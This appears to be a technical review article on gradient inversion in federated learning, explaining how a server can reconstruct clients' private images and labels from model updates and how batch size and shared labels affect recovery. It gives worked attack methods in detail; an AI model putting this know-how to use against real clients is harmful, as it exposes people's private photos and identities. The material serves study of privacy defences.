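# How batch size, image resolution, activation functions, local training steps and training stage affect privacy leakage from gradients

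## What clients send, how data are recovered from it, and how recovery is scored

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay where they are. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own records to work out how the shared model should change, and sends only that change to a central server. The server merges the changes from many clients into a new version of the model and sends it back to them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because people's photographs and everything they type, including passwords, would make good training data, but people have good reasons not to upload them.

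What a client sends is usually called an update. It contains no photographs, but the client computes it from photographs, so it carries traces of them. Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from an update and the model that produced it. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017), Phong, Aono and colleagues pointed out that local data could leak to a server that only studied what it received. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) likewise notes that keeping data on local devices does not by itself ensure privacy.

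How much an attacker can recover depends in part on choices that any training run requires. Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage*, list five: the batch size (how many examples the client averages over when it computes a gradient), the image resolution, the activation function, the amount of local training before an update is sent, and how far training has progressed. They also warn that careful settings do not guarantee protection. Attackers had already reconstructed recognisable images from the gradients of very deep networks and from batches of 100. Device memory or the model's requirements also often determine these settings before privacy is considered.

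### From private data to an update

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind is the linear, or fully connected, layer. Each neuron in this layer produces one output by multiplying each input by a separate weight, adding up the products, and adding a number called its bias. An activation function, which is fixed and nonlinear, then transforms each output. The common ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across the whole picture, and end with a linear layer that has one neuron per class.

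Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its weights and biases. For each example, the network produces an answer, and a loss function turns the gap between that answer and the correct label into a single number. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate, $\eta$, controls the size of the step.

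A gradient therefore has one number for each of the model's parameters. For ResNet-18, the image network used in much of this research, that is about 11 million numbers, while a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072. McMahan and colleagues observed that an update, despite its length, can never contain more information than the data it was computed from, and they expected it to contain much less in general. But they also noted that if a model takes word counts as its input, the nonzero entries of the gradient correspond exactly to the words the person has typed.

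Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to a random selection of clients. In FedSGD, each selected client $k$ computes one gradient $g_k$, averaged over its $n_k$ examples, and sends it back. The server weights the gradients by the amount of data behind each and takes one step,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k ,$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples.

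This spends a whole round of communication on a single step, and on phones communication is the scarce resource. In FedAvg the client takes many steps on its own before it reports. It splits its data into batches of size $B$, changes its weights once per batch (a local step), goes through all its data $E$ times, and then sends the changed weights, which the server averages with those from other clients. The number of local steps is

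$$u_k = E\,\frac{n_k}{B}.$$

A client that makes 20 passes over 600 examples in batches of 50 takes 240 local steps. If one batch holds all the examples and the client makes only one pass, it takes one step, and FedAvg becomes FedSGD. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with FedAvg than with FedSGD. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, say that real systems are typically based on FedAvg.

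After one local step, the server can recover the gradient by subtracting the returned weights from the ones it sent out and dividing by the learning rate: $(w_t - w_{t+1}^k)/\eta = g_k$. After several steps, the same calculation yields a sum of gradients. The client computed all but the first of these at intermediate weights that the server never saw, which makes reconstruction harder.

### Who sees the update

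Most research assumes that the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and analyses the updates on its own machines, so clients have nothing to notice. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) allow this server to store each client's updates and process them separately, but not to redesign the model to suit the attack or send out parameters that training did not produce. A malicious server does those last two things, and Geiping and colleagues call the attack near-trivial when they are allowed.

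Others can attack too. In *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020) consider an intruder who has partly compromised a client's device. The intruder cannot open the private data but can intercept the update before it leaves and run the saved model. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) also consider training without a server, where participants pass gradients to their neighbours, so any neighbour can attack.

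Data recovery depends heavily on what the attacker knows besides the update. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank the assumptions in published attacks from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 covers the gradient, the model, the dimensions of the data and the number of examples, all of which a server normally has. Level 1 adds simple priors, meaning general knowledge about likely data, such as that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. At level 2 the attacker knows enough about the client's data to train an image generator on similar data, and at level 3 the attacker knows the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. At level 4 the attacker has the batch normalisation statistics, which are the means and variances a normalisation layer uses to rescale its inputs, and at level 5 the attacker behaves maliciously.

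Du and colleagues consider only levels 0 and 1 easy to obtain in practice. They may be too optimistic about level 3, since a server that sets the learning rate and batch size knows them.

All of these attackers need to see an individual client's update. Cryptographic protocols that reveal only the sum of many clients' updates prevent an honest-but-curious server from doing so, though Du and colleagues note that these protocols require a lot of computation and communication.

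### Exact recovery from a linear layer

With a linear layer the attacker needs no search, only division. Take a neuron $i$ with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, weights $W_{ij}$ and bias $b_i$. Before the activation function, its output is

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i .$$

Write $\delta_i = \partial L / \partial z_i$ for the neuron's error signal, the rate at which the loss $L$ changes as $z_i$ changes. A small rise in the weight $W_{ij}$ raises $z_i$ by $x_j$ times as much. A small rise in the bias raises $z_i$ by exactly the same amount. The chain rule then gives

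$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j , \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i .$$

Both quantities are entries in the gradient that the client sends, and their quotient is $x_j$.

Suppose the private input is (2, −1) and a neuron's error signal is 0.3. The weight gradient is then (0.6, −0.3) and the bias gradient is 0.3. The server divides the first by the second and recovers the input, since 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and −0.3 / 0.3 = −1. It does not need the weights, the label or any prior knowledge of the data. Another neuron in the same layer, with an error signal of −0.05, would have a weight gradient of (−0.1, 0.05) and a bias gradient of −0.05, and dividing them would again give (2, −1). If a layer has hundreds of active neurons, the server can recover the input separately from each one's gradients.

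*A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) credits this rule to Phong and colleagues, and *ARES* (2026), which calls it linear layer leakage, still describes it as a common strategy. The rule has three conditions.

Recovery requires a nonzero error signal. When a ReLU neuron's $z_i$ is negative, small changes to the weights leave its output at zero, so its weight and bias gradients are both zero and the attacker gets 0/0. However, the attacker needs only one active neuron to recover the input.

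These attacks require a bias, so Scheliga and colleagues point out that removing the biases from all linear layers can easily mitigate them without harming the model. The protection is limited, because the weight gradient of a neuron is still $\delta_i$ times the input, which gives the attacker the input up to an unknown factor. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Aono and colleagues, whose output is proportional to the private data in the same way. A photograph multiplied by an unknown factor has the wrong contrast or appears as a negative, but the people in it are still recognizable.

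Finally, only one example must have activated the neuron. If several did, the division returns a blend of them, though Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, have found ways to separate whole batches exactly into their individual examples.

What the attacker gets also depends on where the linear layer sits in the network. If it comes first, its input is the data. If it comes last, as in most image classifiers, its input is a list of features that earlier layers extracted from the picture. These features carry some information about the picture but are not its pixels.

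Geiping and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks that consist of linear layers from the input upwards. A single layer with a bias is enough to reconstruct the network's input uniquely, as long as every linear layer has at least one nonzero error signal. At the layer with the bias, the bias gradient is the error signal, so dividing the weight gradient by a nonzero bias gradient gives that layer's input. The attacker knows the weights and can use the chain rule to compute the error signals one layer closer to the data. Dividing that layer's weight gradient by one of its nonzero error signals gives its input, and the attacker repeats these steps down to the data. A defence that removes biases must therefore remove all of them.

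### Gradient matching

Image networks rarely begin with a linear layer, so for most of them the attacker has to search for the data. Zhu and colleagues introduced gradient matching, the procedure on which nearly all later attacks are based. It reverses ordinary training by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the data.

The attacker begins with a dummy image of random noise and a dummy label. It feeds both into the model, computes the loss, and obtains the gradient that a client would have sent if the dummy had been its data. It then measures how far this dummy gradient lies from the one it observed. Zhu and colleagues use the squared error, the sum over all parameters of the squared differences:

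$$D(x', y') = \left\| \nabla_w L(x', y') - g \right\|^2 ,$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the dummy image and label and $g$ is the observed gradient. Next the attacker works out, for every pixel of the dummy, whether raising or lowering it would shrink $D$, and shifts all the pixels accordingly. It repeats this until the distance stops falling. Each repetition takes one forward pass through the network and two backward passes, one for the dummy gradient and one for the effect of the pixels on the distance. The latter differentiates something that is already a derivative, which is one reason why the activation function matters.

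A model with a single weight illustrates how an attacker can recover data from a gradient. Let the prediction be $wx$ with $w = 1$, let the label be 0, and let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient with respect to $w$ is then $x^2$, so a client whose private value is 2 sends 4. The attacker first guesses 1, whose gradient is 1, so the squared distance between the two gradients is (1 − 4)² = 9. The slope of this distance at the guess is −12, so a step size of 0.05 moves the guess to 1.6. The next two steps move it to about 2.06 and then about 1.96, and further steps converge to 2.

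If the attacker had started from −1, the same corrections would have led to −2, which also has a gradient of 4. So a perfect gradient match does not prove that the recovered data are correct. In large networks, the search can also get stuck at an image whose gradient does not match, even though no small correction would improve the match.

Zhu and colleagues used this method to recover near-identical copies of small images with untrained networks. They also recovered most of the wording of three sentences they fed to BERT, a language model.

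Geiping and colleagues changed the distance. They argue that the length of a gradient mostly reflects the state of training, that is, how well the model already fits the example, while its direction carries the information about the example itself. They therefore compare directions only, with the cosine distance, which is 0 when two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the observed gradient is (0.6, −0.3) and the dummy gradient is (0.06, −0.03), the squared error is about 0.36 and the cosine distance is 0. They also add a smoothness term. The whole objective is to find the image $x'$ that minimises

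$$1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(x', y),\, g \rangle}{\|\nabla_w L(x', y)\|\;\|g\|} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x') .$$

TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for speckled noise and fairly low for a natural photograph, so the term steers the search towards images that look like photographs. The number $\alpha$ sets the term's weight relative to the match. Squared error and cosine distance both remain in use, and *TIP* (2026) gives them side by side as the attacker's objective. Some attackers search over the inputs or parameters of an image generator instead of over pixels, which imposes a much stronger prior.

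The label $y$ in this formula has no prime because the attacker usually infers it before reconstructing the image. Classifiers commonly convert their outputs into probabilities, and with the usual loss, the error signal of each output neuron is the probability of its class, minus 1 if that class is correct. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to three classes and the second is correct. The error signals are then 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. These are also the bias gradients of the last layer, so the attacker can identify the label by finding the only negative value.

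Wei et al. obtain the label from the sign of the gradient, while Geiping et al. and Guo et al. assume that the attacker already has it. According to Scheliga et al., knowing the label in advance makes the search faster and more stable. Du et al. point out that labels can themselves be private, for instance when they record what somebody bought. They add that newer methods also infer how many examples of each class a batch contained.

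### Scoring a reconstruction

Experimenters have the original images, so they can measure how close a reconstruction comes. The plainest measure is the mean squared error, or MSE. For an image with $M$ pixel values $x_i$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

Lower is closer. (Wei and colleagues describe their MSE as a root mean square deviation, but their formula has no root in it.) The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, with higher values for closer images. When pixel values run from 0 to 1,

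$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\,\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE}) .$$

An MSE of 0.00022 converts to a PSNR of about 36.6 dB and corresponds to a typical pixel error of 1.5% of the range from black to white, which few people would notice. An MSE of 0.01 converts to 20 dB and corresponds to a typical error of 10%, which is visible but leaves most pictures recognisable. The conversion is exact for one image, but the average PSNR over many images is not the PSNR of their average MSE, because a few near-perfect reconstructions raise the average PSNR.

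Geiping and colleagues used this scale to measure how much each part of their attack contributes. On ten images and a trained ResNet-18, the complete attack reached 20.1 dB. Removing the smoothness term barely changed the result (20.0 dB), while replacing the cosine distance with the squared error lowered it to 15.1 dB. Replacing Adam, the optimiser that carries out the corrections, with L-BFGS, which Zhu and colleagues had used, lowered it to 5.1 dB.

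Yet on a small, smooth, untrained network, the older combination of squared error and L-BFGS reached 46 dB, while the newer attack reached 18 dB. A low score measures only how one attack performed on one network, and Geiping and colleagues say that an attack's failure with default settings does not guarantee security.

PSNR treats every pixel alike and has no notion of shapes. The structural similarity index, SSIM, tries to do better by comparing brightness, contrast and pattern:

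$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x \mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of an image's pixel values, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is the covariance of the two images, which is high when they are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ (0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1) prevent division by values near zero. Identical images score 1.

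PSNR and SSIM can differ in how they score a blank image. Consider a photograph whose pixel values have a variance of 0.04, "reconstructed" as a uniform grey of the same average brightness. The MSE equals the variance, so the PSNR is 14 dB. The covariance is zero, and the SSIM is 0.02. The 14 dB score is a useful baseline for interpreting PSNR values in the low teens.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes the original and reconstructed images through a neural network trained for vision and measures how much the network's internal activations differ. Identical images score 0, and lower scores mean greater similarity. The metric is meant to match human judgement better than pixel differences do. Du and colleagues adopt their own convention that a reconstruction with an LPIPS above 0.1 no longer discloses the original.

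Scores don't always match how good a reconstruction looks to a person. Geiping and colleagues attacked a small ResNet before and after training and found that the pictures from the trained network looked better, even though their average score was lower (13.9 dB, compared with 19.8 dB before training). Overall resemblance can also overstate the damage when the secret is a detail that the attack fails to recover. For example, some of the reconstructions by Du and colleagues show clock faces with a good outline but no legible time.

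The attack success rate is the share of attacked examples that a study counts as reconstructed, so it depends on the study's criterion for reconstruction. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful when it converges, for example when the distance between the two gradients falls below a set threshold. A threshold of 0.0001 worked well across their datasets. Taken literally, this criterion tests whether the gradients match, not whether the images do, so a search that ended at −2 in the one-weight example would count as a success.

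Du and colleagues count an image as reconstructed when its PSNR exceeds 18 dB and its LPIPS is below 0.1. Their batch reconstruction rate is the share of images in a batch that meet both thresholds. Their worst-sample reconstruction rate estimates how likely an attacker with ten random starts is to recover the most exposed image in the batch.

In their main results, though, they report averages because, they argue, images in the same batch tend to be recovered equally well or badly. But in a batch of 100, Geiping and colleagues found that most recovered images were unrecognisable and a few were clear. The average does not reflect the privacy loss of a client whose image is among the clear ones.

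### Three studies that vary the settings

Most of the measurements for the five settings come from three studies with rather different designs. The images come from standard collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, LFW contains faces found on the web, and CelebA contains celebrity portraits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 × 32 pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. ImageNet contains larger photographs, which experimenters often scale to 224 × 224 pixels.

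| Study | Networks and images | Attack by gradient matching | Amount of data | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | LeNet on MNIST and LFW; ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Squared error, L-BFGS, at most 300 iterations | 100 images per dataset, 10 random seeds | Success rate, MSE, SSIM, iterations |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CelebA | Cosine distance with total variation, Adam, 24,000 iterations | 64 images per dataset | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS |
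| Du and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet; nine networks for the stage of training | Four variants, Adam, 8,000 iterations when searching over pixels | Batches of 1 to 100 images; 32 to 512 pixels a side | Mainly LPIPS; PSNR for the stage of training |

Wei and colleagues' experiments are now mostly of historical interest because they used LeNet, a very small network, reduced the LFW faces to 32 × 32 pixels, and kept only the 106 people with more than 14 pictures each. Their attack starts from a small random tile repeated across the image, which converges faster than plain noise. It also adds a term that penalises a dummy image if the model's output for it differs from the inferred label.

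Their limit of 300 iterations is not comparable with 24,000, because one L-BFGS iteration involves far more computation than one Adam step. When Wei and colleagues ran the attack of Geiping and colleagues on LFW, it needed 4,527 iterations on average, compared with 25 for their own attack.

More seriously, Wei and colleagues average image quality over successful reconstructions only. If an attack on ten images recovered two with an SSIM of 0.95 and failed on the other eight, the study would report a success rate of 20% and an SSIM of 0.95. Their MSE and SSIM figures therefore need to be read alongside the success rate, because as that rate falls, they describe only the shrinking group of images that the attack still recovers.

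Guo and colleagues also test five attacks that the table does not show: three in which an honest-but-curious server uses generators or other learned inversion models, and two in which a malicious server tampers with the model. Their main attack weights the smoothness term at 0.01 for CIFAR images and 0.000001 for ImageNet, so comparing its results on small and large images also compares a strong prior with a very weak one.

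Du and colleagues used four variants of gradient matching. One matched gradients alone, and the other three added total variation, batch normalisation statistics and a search through an image generator, respectively. They tested batch size, resolution and local steps on a ResNet-18 with its initial random weights. To test the effect of training stage, they had five clients train each of nine networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked the current model in every round.

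Their resolution test also has a confound. The images of 32 and 64 pixels a side come from CIFAR-10 and those of 128 and above come from ImageNet, so the dataset changes along with the resolution between 64 and 128 pixels.

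## Batch size

A client that trains on a batch computes one gradient per example, adds them and divides by the batch size $B$. It sends only this average to the server. A server that knows $B$ can undo the division, so any protection comes from the addition. Many different sets of gradients have the same sum, so the sum alone doesn't determine the individual gradients.

### How averaging mixes examples

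Suppose the batch contains the earlier example, whose private input was (2, −1) and whose error signal at the neuron was 0.3, and a second example with input (1, 3) and error signal 0.2. The first example contributes a weight gradient of (0.6, −0.3) and a bias gradient of 0.3. The second contributes (0.2, 0.6) and 0.2. The client sends the averages, (0.4, 0.15) and 0.25. When the server divides the averaged weight gradient by the averaged bias gradient, it gets (1.6, 0.6), which is neither input.

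In general the division returns

$$\frac{\sum_k \delta_k\,x_k}{\sum_k \delta_k},$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$-th example in the batch and $\delta_k$ is its error signal. This is an average of the inputs with the error signals as weights, here 60% and 40%. If the signals have opposite signs, the result can lie far from both inputs: with −0.2 in place of 0.2, the server gets (4, −9).

The same formula shows how a batch can hide most of its examples and still expose one. If the error signals are 0.3 and 0.003, the server gets about (1.99, −0.96), which is almost exactly the first input. An example that the model gets badly wrong has a large error signal, so it can stand out when the model handles the rest of the batch well.

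Another neuron mixes the same inputs in different proportions. With error signals of 0.1 and 0.4, it would return (1.2, 2.2), which lies on the same straight line through the two private inputs as (1.6, 0.6). Algebraic attacks use such relations to separate whole batches, so mixing in a linear layer protects the inputs less than it appears to.

### A larger search with interchangeable answers

Gradient matching has to reconstruct every image in the batch at once. One colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 unknown values and a batch of 64 has 196,608, while the gradient stays the same length. Guo and colleagues give this growth as the intuitive reason larger batches are harder to attack.

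In the one-weight model, a private value $x$ has the gradient $x^2$. If the batch contains 2 and 1, their gradients are 4 and 1, and the client sends the average, 2.5. The attacker must then find two numbers whose squares add up to 5. Every point on a circle satisfies this condition, including (2, 1), (1, 2) and roughly (1.58, 1.58).

The answer (1, 2) is the right batch in another order. An average does not depend on the order of the examples, and a batch of eight has 40,320 possible orders. Not knowing the order does not protect privacy, since the attacker still recovers the images. It can hamper the search, though, because a dummy image may start between two real ones and drift towards a blend of both. It also complicates scoring. *GRNN* (Ren, Deng and Xie, 2022) treats scoring as an assignment problem, pairing each recovered image with one original so that the pairs fit as well as possible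 overall.

The answer (1.58, 1.58) is a real loss of information. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, derive a condition under which such losses must occur. Let $d$ be the number of model parameters and $p$ the number of values in one example. The update is then a function with $Bp$ inputs and $d$ outputs. Its Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which each output responds to each input, has $d$ rows and $Bp$ columns, and its rank cannot exceed the smaller of the two. When $d < Bp$, some small changes to the batch therefore have no first-order effect on the update. If the function is also smooth and the rank stays constant around the private batch, there are other batches, arbitrarily close to it and with the same labels, that produce exactly the same update. A sufficient batch size is

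$$B \ge \left\lfloor \frac{d}{p} \right\rfloor + 1 .$$

The one-weight model has $d = p = 1$, so two examples are enough, and the matching batches form the circle. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so by this formula it would need a batch of roughly 3,600 images of 32 × 32 pixels, or roughly 75 images of 224 × 224.

A batch above this threshold is not necessarily private. Zhang and colleagues point out that their result sets no minimum distance between the batches that share an update, so these batches may differ only by changes too small to see. In that case, an attacker who recovers any of them has recovered the photographs. An attacker can also use a prior to rule out some of the candidates. The theorem covers continuous inputs such as pixel values and does not automatically extend to text, where the alternatives must be actual words. A batch below the threshold is not necessarily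 recoverable either. In practice, attacks on small images work less well at batch sizes far below 3,600, because the search fails or because quite different batches have nearly the same gradient.

### Measured recovery from batches

Wei and colleagues attacked the small LeNet network on LFW faces, with up to 16 faces in a batch.

| Batch size | Success rate | SSIM | MSE | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
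| 1 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.00022 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.635 | 0.0067 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.525 | 0.0080 | 25.6 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.456 | 0.0090 | 26.1 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.401 | 0.0100 | 25.7 |

The attack's success rate stays high until the batch size reaches eight, then falls sharply. Image quality, however, drops most between batch sizes 1 and 2, where SSIM falls from 0.998 to 0.635 and the typical pixel error rises from 1.5% to about 8% of the range from black to white. Increasing the batch size from 2 to 16 raises that error only to 10%.

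The two columns differ because an attack counts as successful when the gradients match. At batch size 2, the attack nearly always found a pair of images with the right average gradient, but those images were visibly different from the originals. A fixed threshold also allows larger errors as the batch grows, because an error in one image of a batch of 16 shifts the average gradient by only a sixteenth as much as it would alone. SSIM and MSE cover only the successful attacks, so the figures for batch size 16 describe the best 13% of attacks.

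The other attacks more likely failed because the search got stuck than because it was slow. Successful attacks averaged about 26 iterations at every batch size, out of 300 allowed. If slowness were the problem, some attacks would presumably have succeeded late and raised that average.

Ren and colleagues reported recovering data from much larger batches. Their attack feeds a random vector into a generator with two branches, one for images and one for labels, and adjusts the generator's weights rather than the pixels until the gradients match. The image branch starts from a 4 × 4 grid and repeatedly doubles its resolution, so it forms the overall layout before the details. The objective combines the squared error between the gradients, a distance that compares them as distributions, and total variation.

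With LeNet, this attack produced recognisable digits from MNIST batches of 256, whereas the original attack by Zhu and colleagues failed above 8. On CIFAR-100 and LFW, the original attack worked only on single images. The new one worked on batches of up to 128 on one of these datasets and 64 on the other, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which is which. With ResNet-18, the limits were much lower, at 16 on MNIST, 4 on CIFAR-100 and 1 on LFW, although a second table in the same paper lists a success on CIFAR-100 at a batch size of 32.

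There are other reasons to treat 256 as a past record rather than a threshold for today's networks. Ren and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if someone could recognise the image. They also replaced every ReLU with a sigmoid, a smoother activation function, to make the calculation tractable. Their PSNR values do not match their own formula. For example, one image with an MSE of 4,107.90 on the scale from 0 to 255 is listed at 38.29 dB, but the formula gives 12.0 dB.

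Their SSIM values are more useful, though they cover only four images per batch size. For CIFAR-100 images enlarged to 256 × 256 and reconstructed from ResNet-18 gradients, the average SSIM was 0.83 at batch size 1, 0.78 at 4 and 0.59 at 8. Geiping and colleagues' attack scored 0.49, 0.42 and 0.30 on the same images, so its average for single images was below the stronger attack's average for batches of eight.

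Averaging gradients over a batch hid labels much less than it hid images. Ren and colleagues could not reconstruct images from LFW batches of 256, but their attack still inferred 99.84% of the labels, and the older attack inferred 79.69%. A label in LFW is a person's identity, so a batch size of 256 did almost nothing to hide who was in the batch.

Unequal error signals may be one reason Geiping and colleagues recovered a few clear images from a batch of 100. Ren and colleagues found that this attack had a relatively low success rate.

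Guo and colleagues measured the effect more systematically by attacking an untrained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the PSNR fell from 21.39 dB for single images to 16.72 dB at batch size 32 and 14.99 dB at 64. On CIFAR-10, where the images are the same size, it fell from 22.03 dB to 12.59 and 12.47 dB. On ImageNet, it fell from 15.75 dB for single images to 12.17 dB at 64. A uniform grey picture can score 12 to 14 dB, so the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores had little room to fall after batch size 32. The choice of network can matter more than batch size, since single images were harder to recover through ResNet-50 than batches of 64 through ResNet-18.

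### A stronger attack on small batches

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) tested batch size on a newer kind of training, in which clients fine-tune a vision transformer using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A vision transformer is a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. Numbers added to each patch, called positional embeddings, mark its place in the picture. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices instead. This cuts the gradient from about 21 million numbers to about 3.5 million, which might be expected to protect the data.

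The attacker is the server, and it searches through a pretrained image generator. It also adds trainable positional embeddings to every layer of the model, and their gradients reveal where each patch belongs. Badiya and colleagues consider this server honest-but-curious because it prescribes the architecture openly and the change does not reduce accuracy. It would count as malicious under the stricter definition, which forbids a server from redesigning the model to suit its attack.

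| Batch size | CIFAR-10: PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | CelebA, 64 × 64: PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.91 | 0.790 | 0.022 | 22.44 | 0.752 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 20.97 | 0.628 | 0.042 | 17.25 | 0.470 | 0.139 |
| 16 | 13.71 | 0.244 | 0.103 | 12.79 | 0.239 | 0.203 |
| 32 | 11.83 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 11.89 | 0.190 | 0.221 |

At batch size 4, the averages on CIFAR-10 still meet both of the thresholds that Du and colleagues set for a reconstructed image, but those for the CelebA faces meet neither. By batch size 16, the PSNR on both datasets is no better than a grey image could achieve.

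Without the added embeddings, the same generator reached only 15.77 dB on single CIFAR-10 images and 12.10 dB on batches of four. Adding the embeddings raised the result for batches of four by almost 9 dB, so testing only the weaker attack would have made a batch size of 4 look safe.

Averaging gradients over a batch degrades reconstructions far less when the attacker manipulates the model's weights. Badiya and colleagues ran one such attack, PEFTLeak, on CIFAR-10, and its SSIM fell only from 0.798 for single images to 0.585 at batch size 32. Their own attack reconstructed images much less accurately at that batch size, with an SSIM of 0.110.

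They also tested secure aggregation, where the server sees only the combined update of several clients. With four clients and four images each, the attack scored 13.52 dB and an SSIM of 0.247, almost the same as for a single client with a batch of 16. This is expected, because in FedSGD averaging the gradients of equally large batches gives the same result as computing the gradient of one combined batch.

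### Batches that share a label

Guo and colleagues got different results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The image size and the network were the same, but the labels differed. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a batch of 32 must repeat labels, while the 64 images they took from CIFAR-100 all had different labels.

To test whether this was the cause, they attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 images and varied how many shared a label. The PSNR was 22.03 dB when all four labels differed, 19.95 dB when two images had the same label, 18.36 dB with three and 14.03 dB with four. LPIPS rose from 0.056 to 0.182 over the same range.

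The first of these values may come from a different experiment, because all three of its quality scores are identical to those that Guo and colleagues give for single CIFAR-10 images. But the drop from 19.95 to 14.03 dB does not depend on that value. A second attack, which trains a network to turn gradients into images, showed the same pattern, with PSNR falling from 21.73 to 12.07 dB.

The error signals of the last layer may explain this. Suppose an untrained network assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten classes. An image from the first class then has an error signal of −0.9 for that class and 0.1 for each of the others. The cosine similarity between the error signals of two images is therefore 1 if they are from the same class and −0.11 if they are not. In the last layer, the weight gradient is the error signal multiplied by the image's features. If the features do not differ much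 between images, the label largely determines the gradient's direction.

Guo and colleagues compared the whole gradient of one image with that of its batch. The cosine similarity was −0.03 when all labels differed, and 0.74, 0.90 and 0.95 when two, three and four images shared a label. In the batch with a single label, each of the four images had a gradient with a similarity of at least 0.945 to the batch gradient. An attacker could therefore fill the dummy batch with four copies of any one of them and already be within a cosine distance of 0.055 of the batch gradient, leaving only that small difference from which to distinguish the four images.

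Shared labels also make the images interchangeable. An attacker who knows that a batch contains one cat, one ship, one frog and one truck can assign each dummy image its own label, which fixes the order. If all four images are cats, all 24 orders fit the gradient equally well.

Guo and colleagues state as a general proposition that the more similar the gradients of different batches are, the harder it is to recover the data from them. To support this, they count the candidates whose gradient lies within a given tolerance of the observed one and treat each as a possible result of the search.

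Wei and colleagues had expected the opposite. They wrote that the attack can effectively reconstruct an entire batch when it contains only one or two classes, as often happens on phones, especially if the classes look alike, as in face or digit recognition. They reported no measurements in which only the labels varied.

The two positions are easier to reconcile because the studies measure success differently. If gradients within a class are nearly parallel, many dummy batches will match the observed gradient, but most will be wrong. Repeated labels could then raise the success rate reported by Wei and colleagues, who compare gradients, and lower the PSNR reported by Guo and colleagues, who compare images. Neither study scored the same batches both ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

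The leaked information may still be sensitive. If four photographs show the same person, a blend of them probably looks like that person, even if the background and expression are wrong. A client whose data come from one class gets some protection for the details that differ between its examples, but much less for what they have in common.

### What the theoretical bounds establish

Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem on how batch size and resolution affect gradient matching. Let $x^*$ be the private batch, $\hat{x}_0$ the dummy batch at the start and $\hat{x}$ the dummy batch after $I$ corrections. The images have $C$ colour channels, height $H$ and width $W$. Then

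$$\|\hat{x} - x^*\|_2 \le \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\mu + L}\right)^{I} \|\hat{x}_0 - x^*\|_2 + \frac{\sqrt{2BCHW(\mu + L)}}{\mu}\,\kappa .$$

Here $\mu$ and $L$ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the attacker's objective, and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on how far the slope of the objective in one training round can differ from its average over several rounds. The first term shrinks as the attack proceeds. The second term remains, and it is proportional to the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of values per image. Guo and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction error is linearly related to this square root, so the attack becomes less accurate as batches and images grow.

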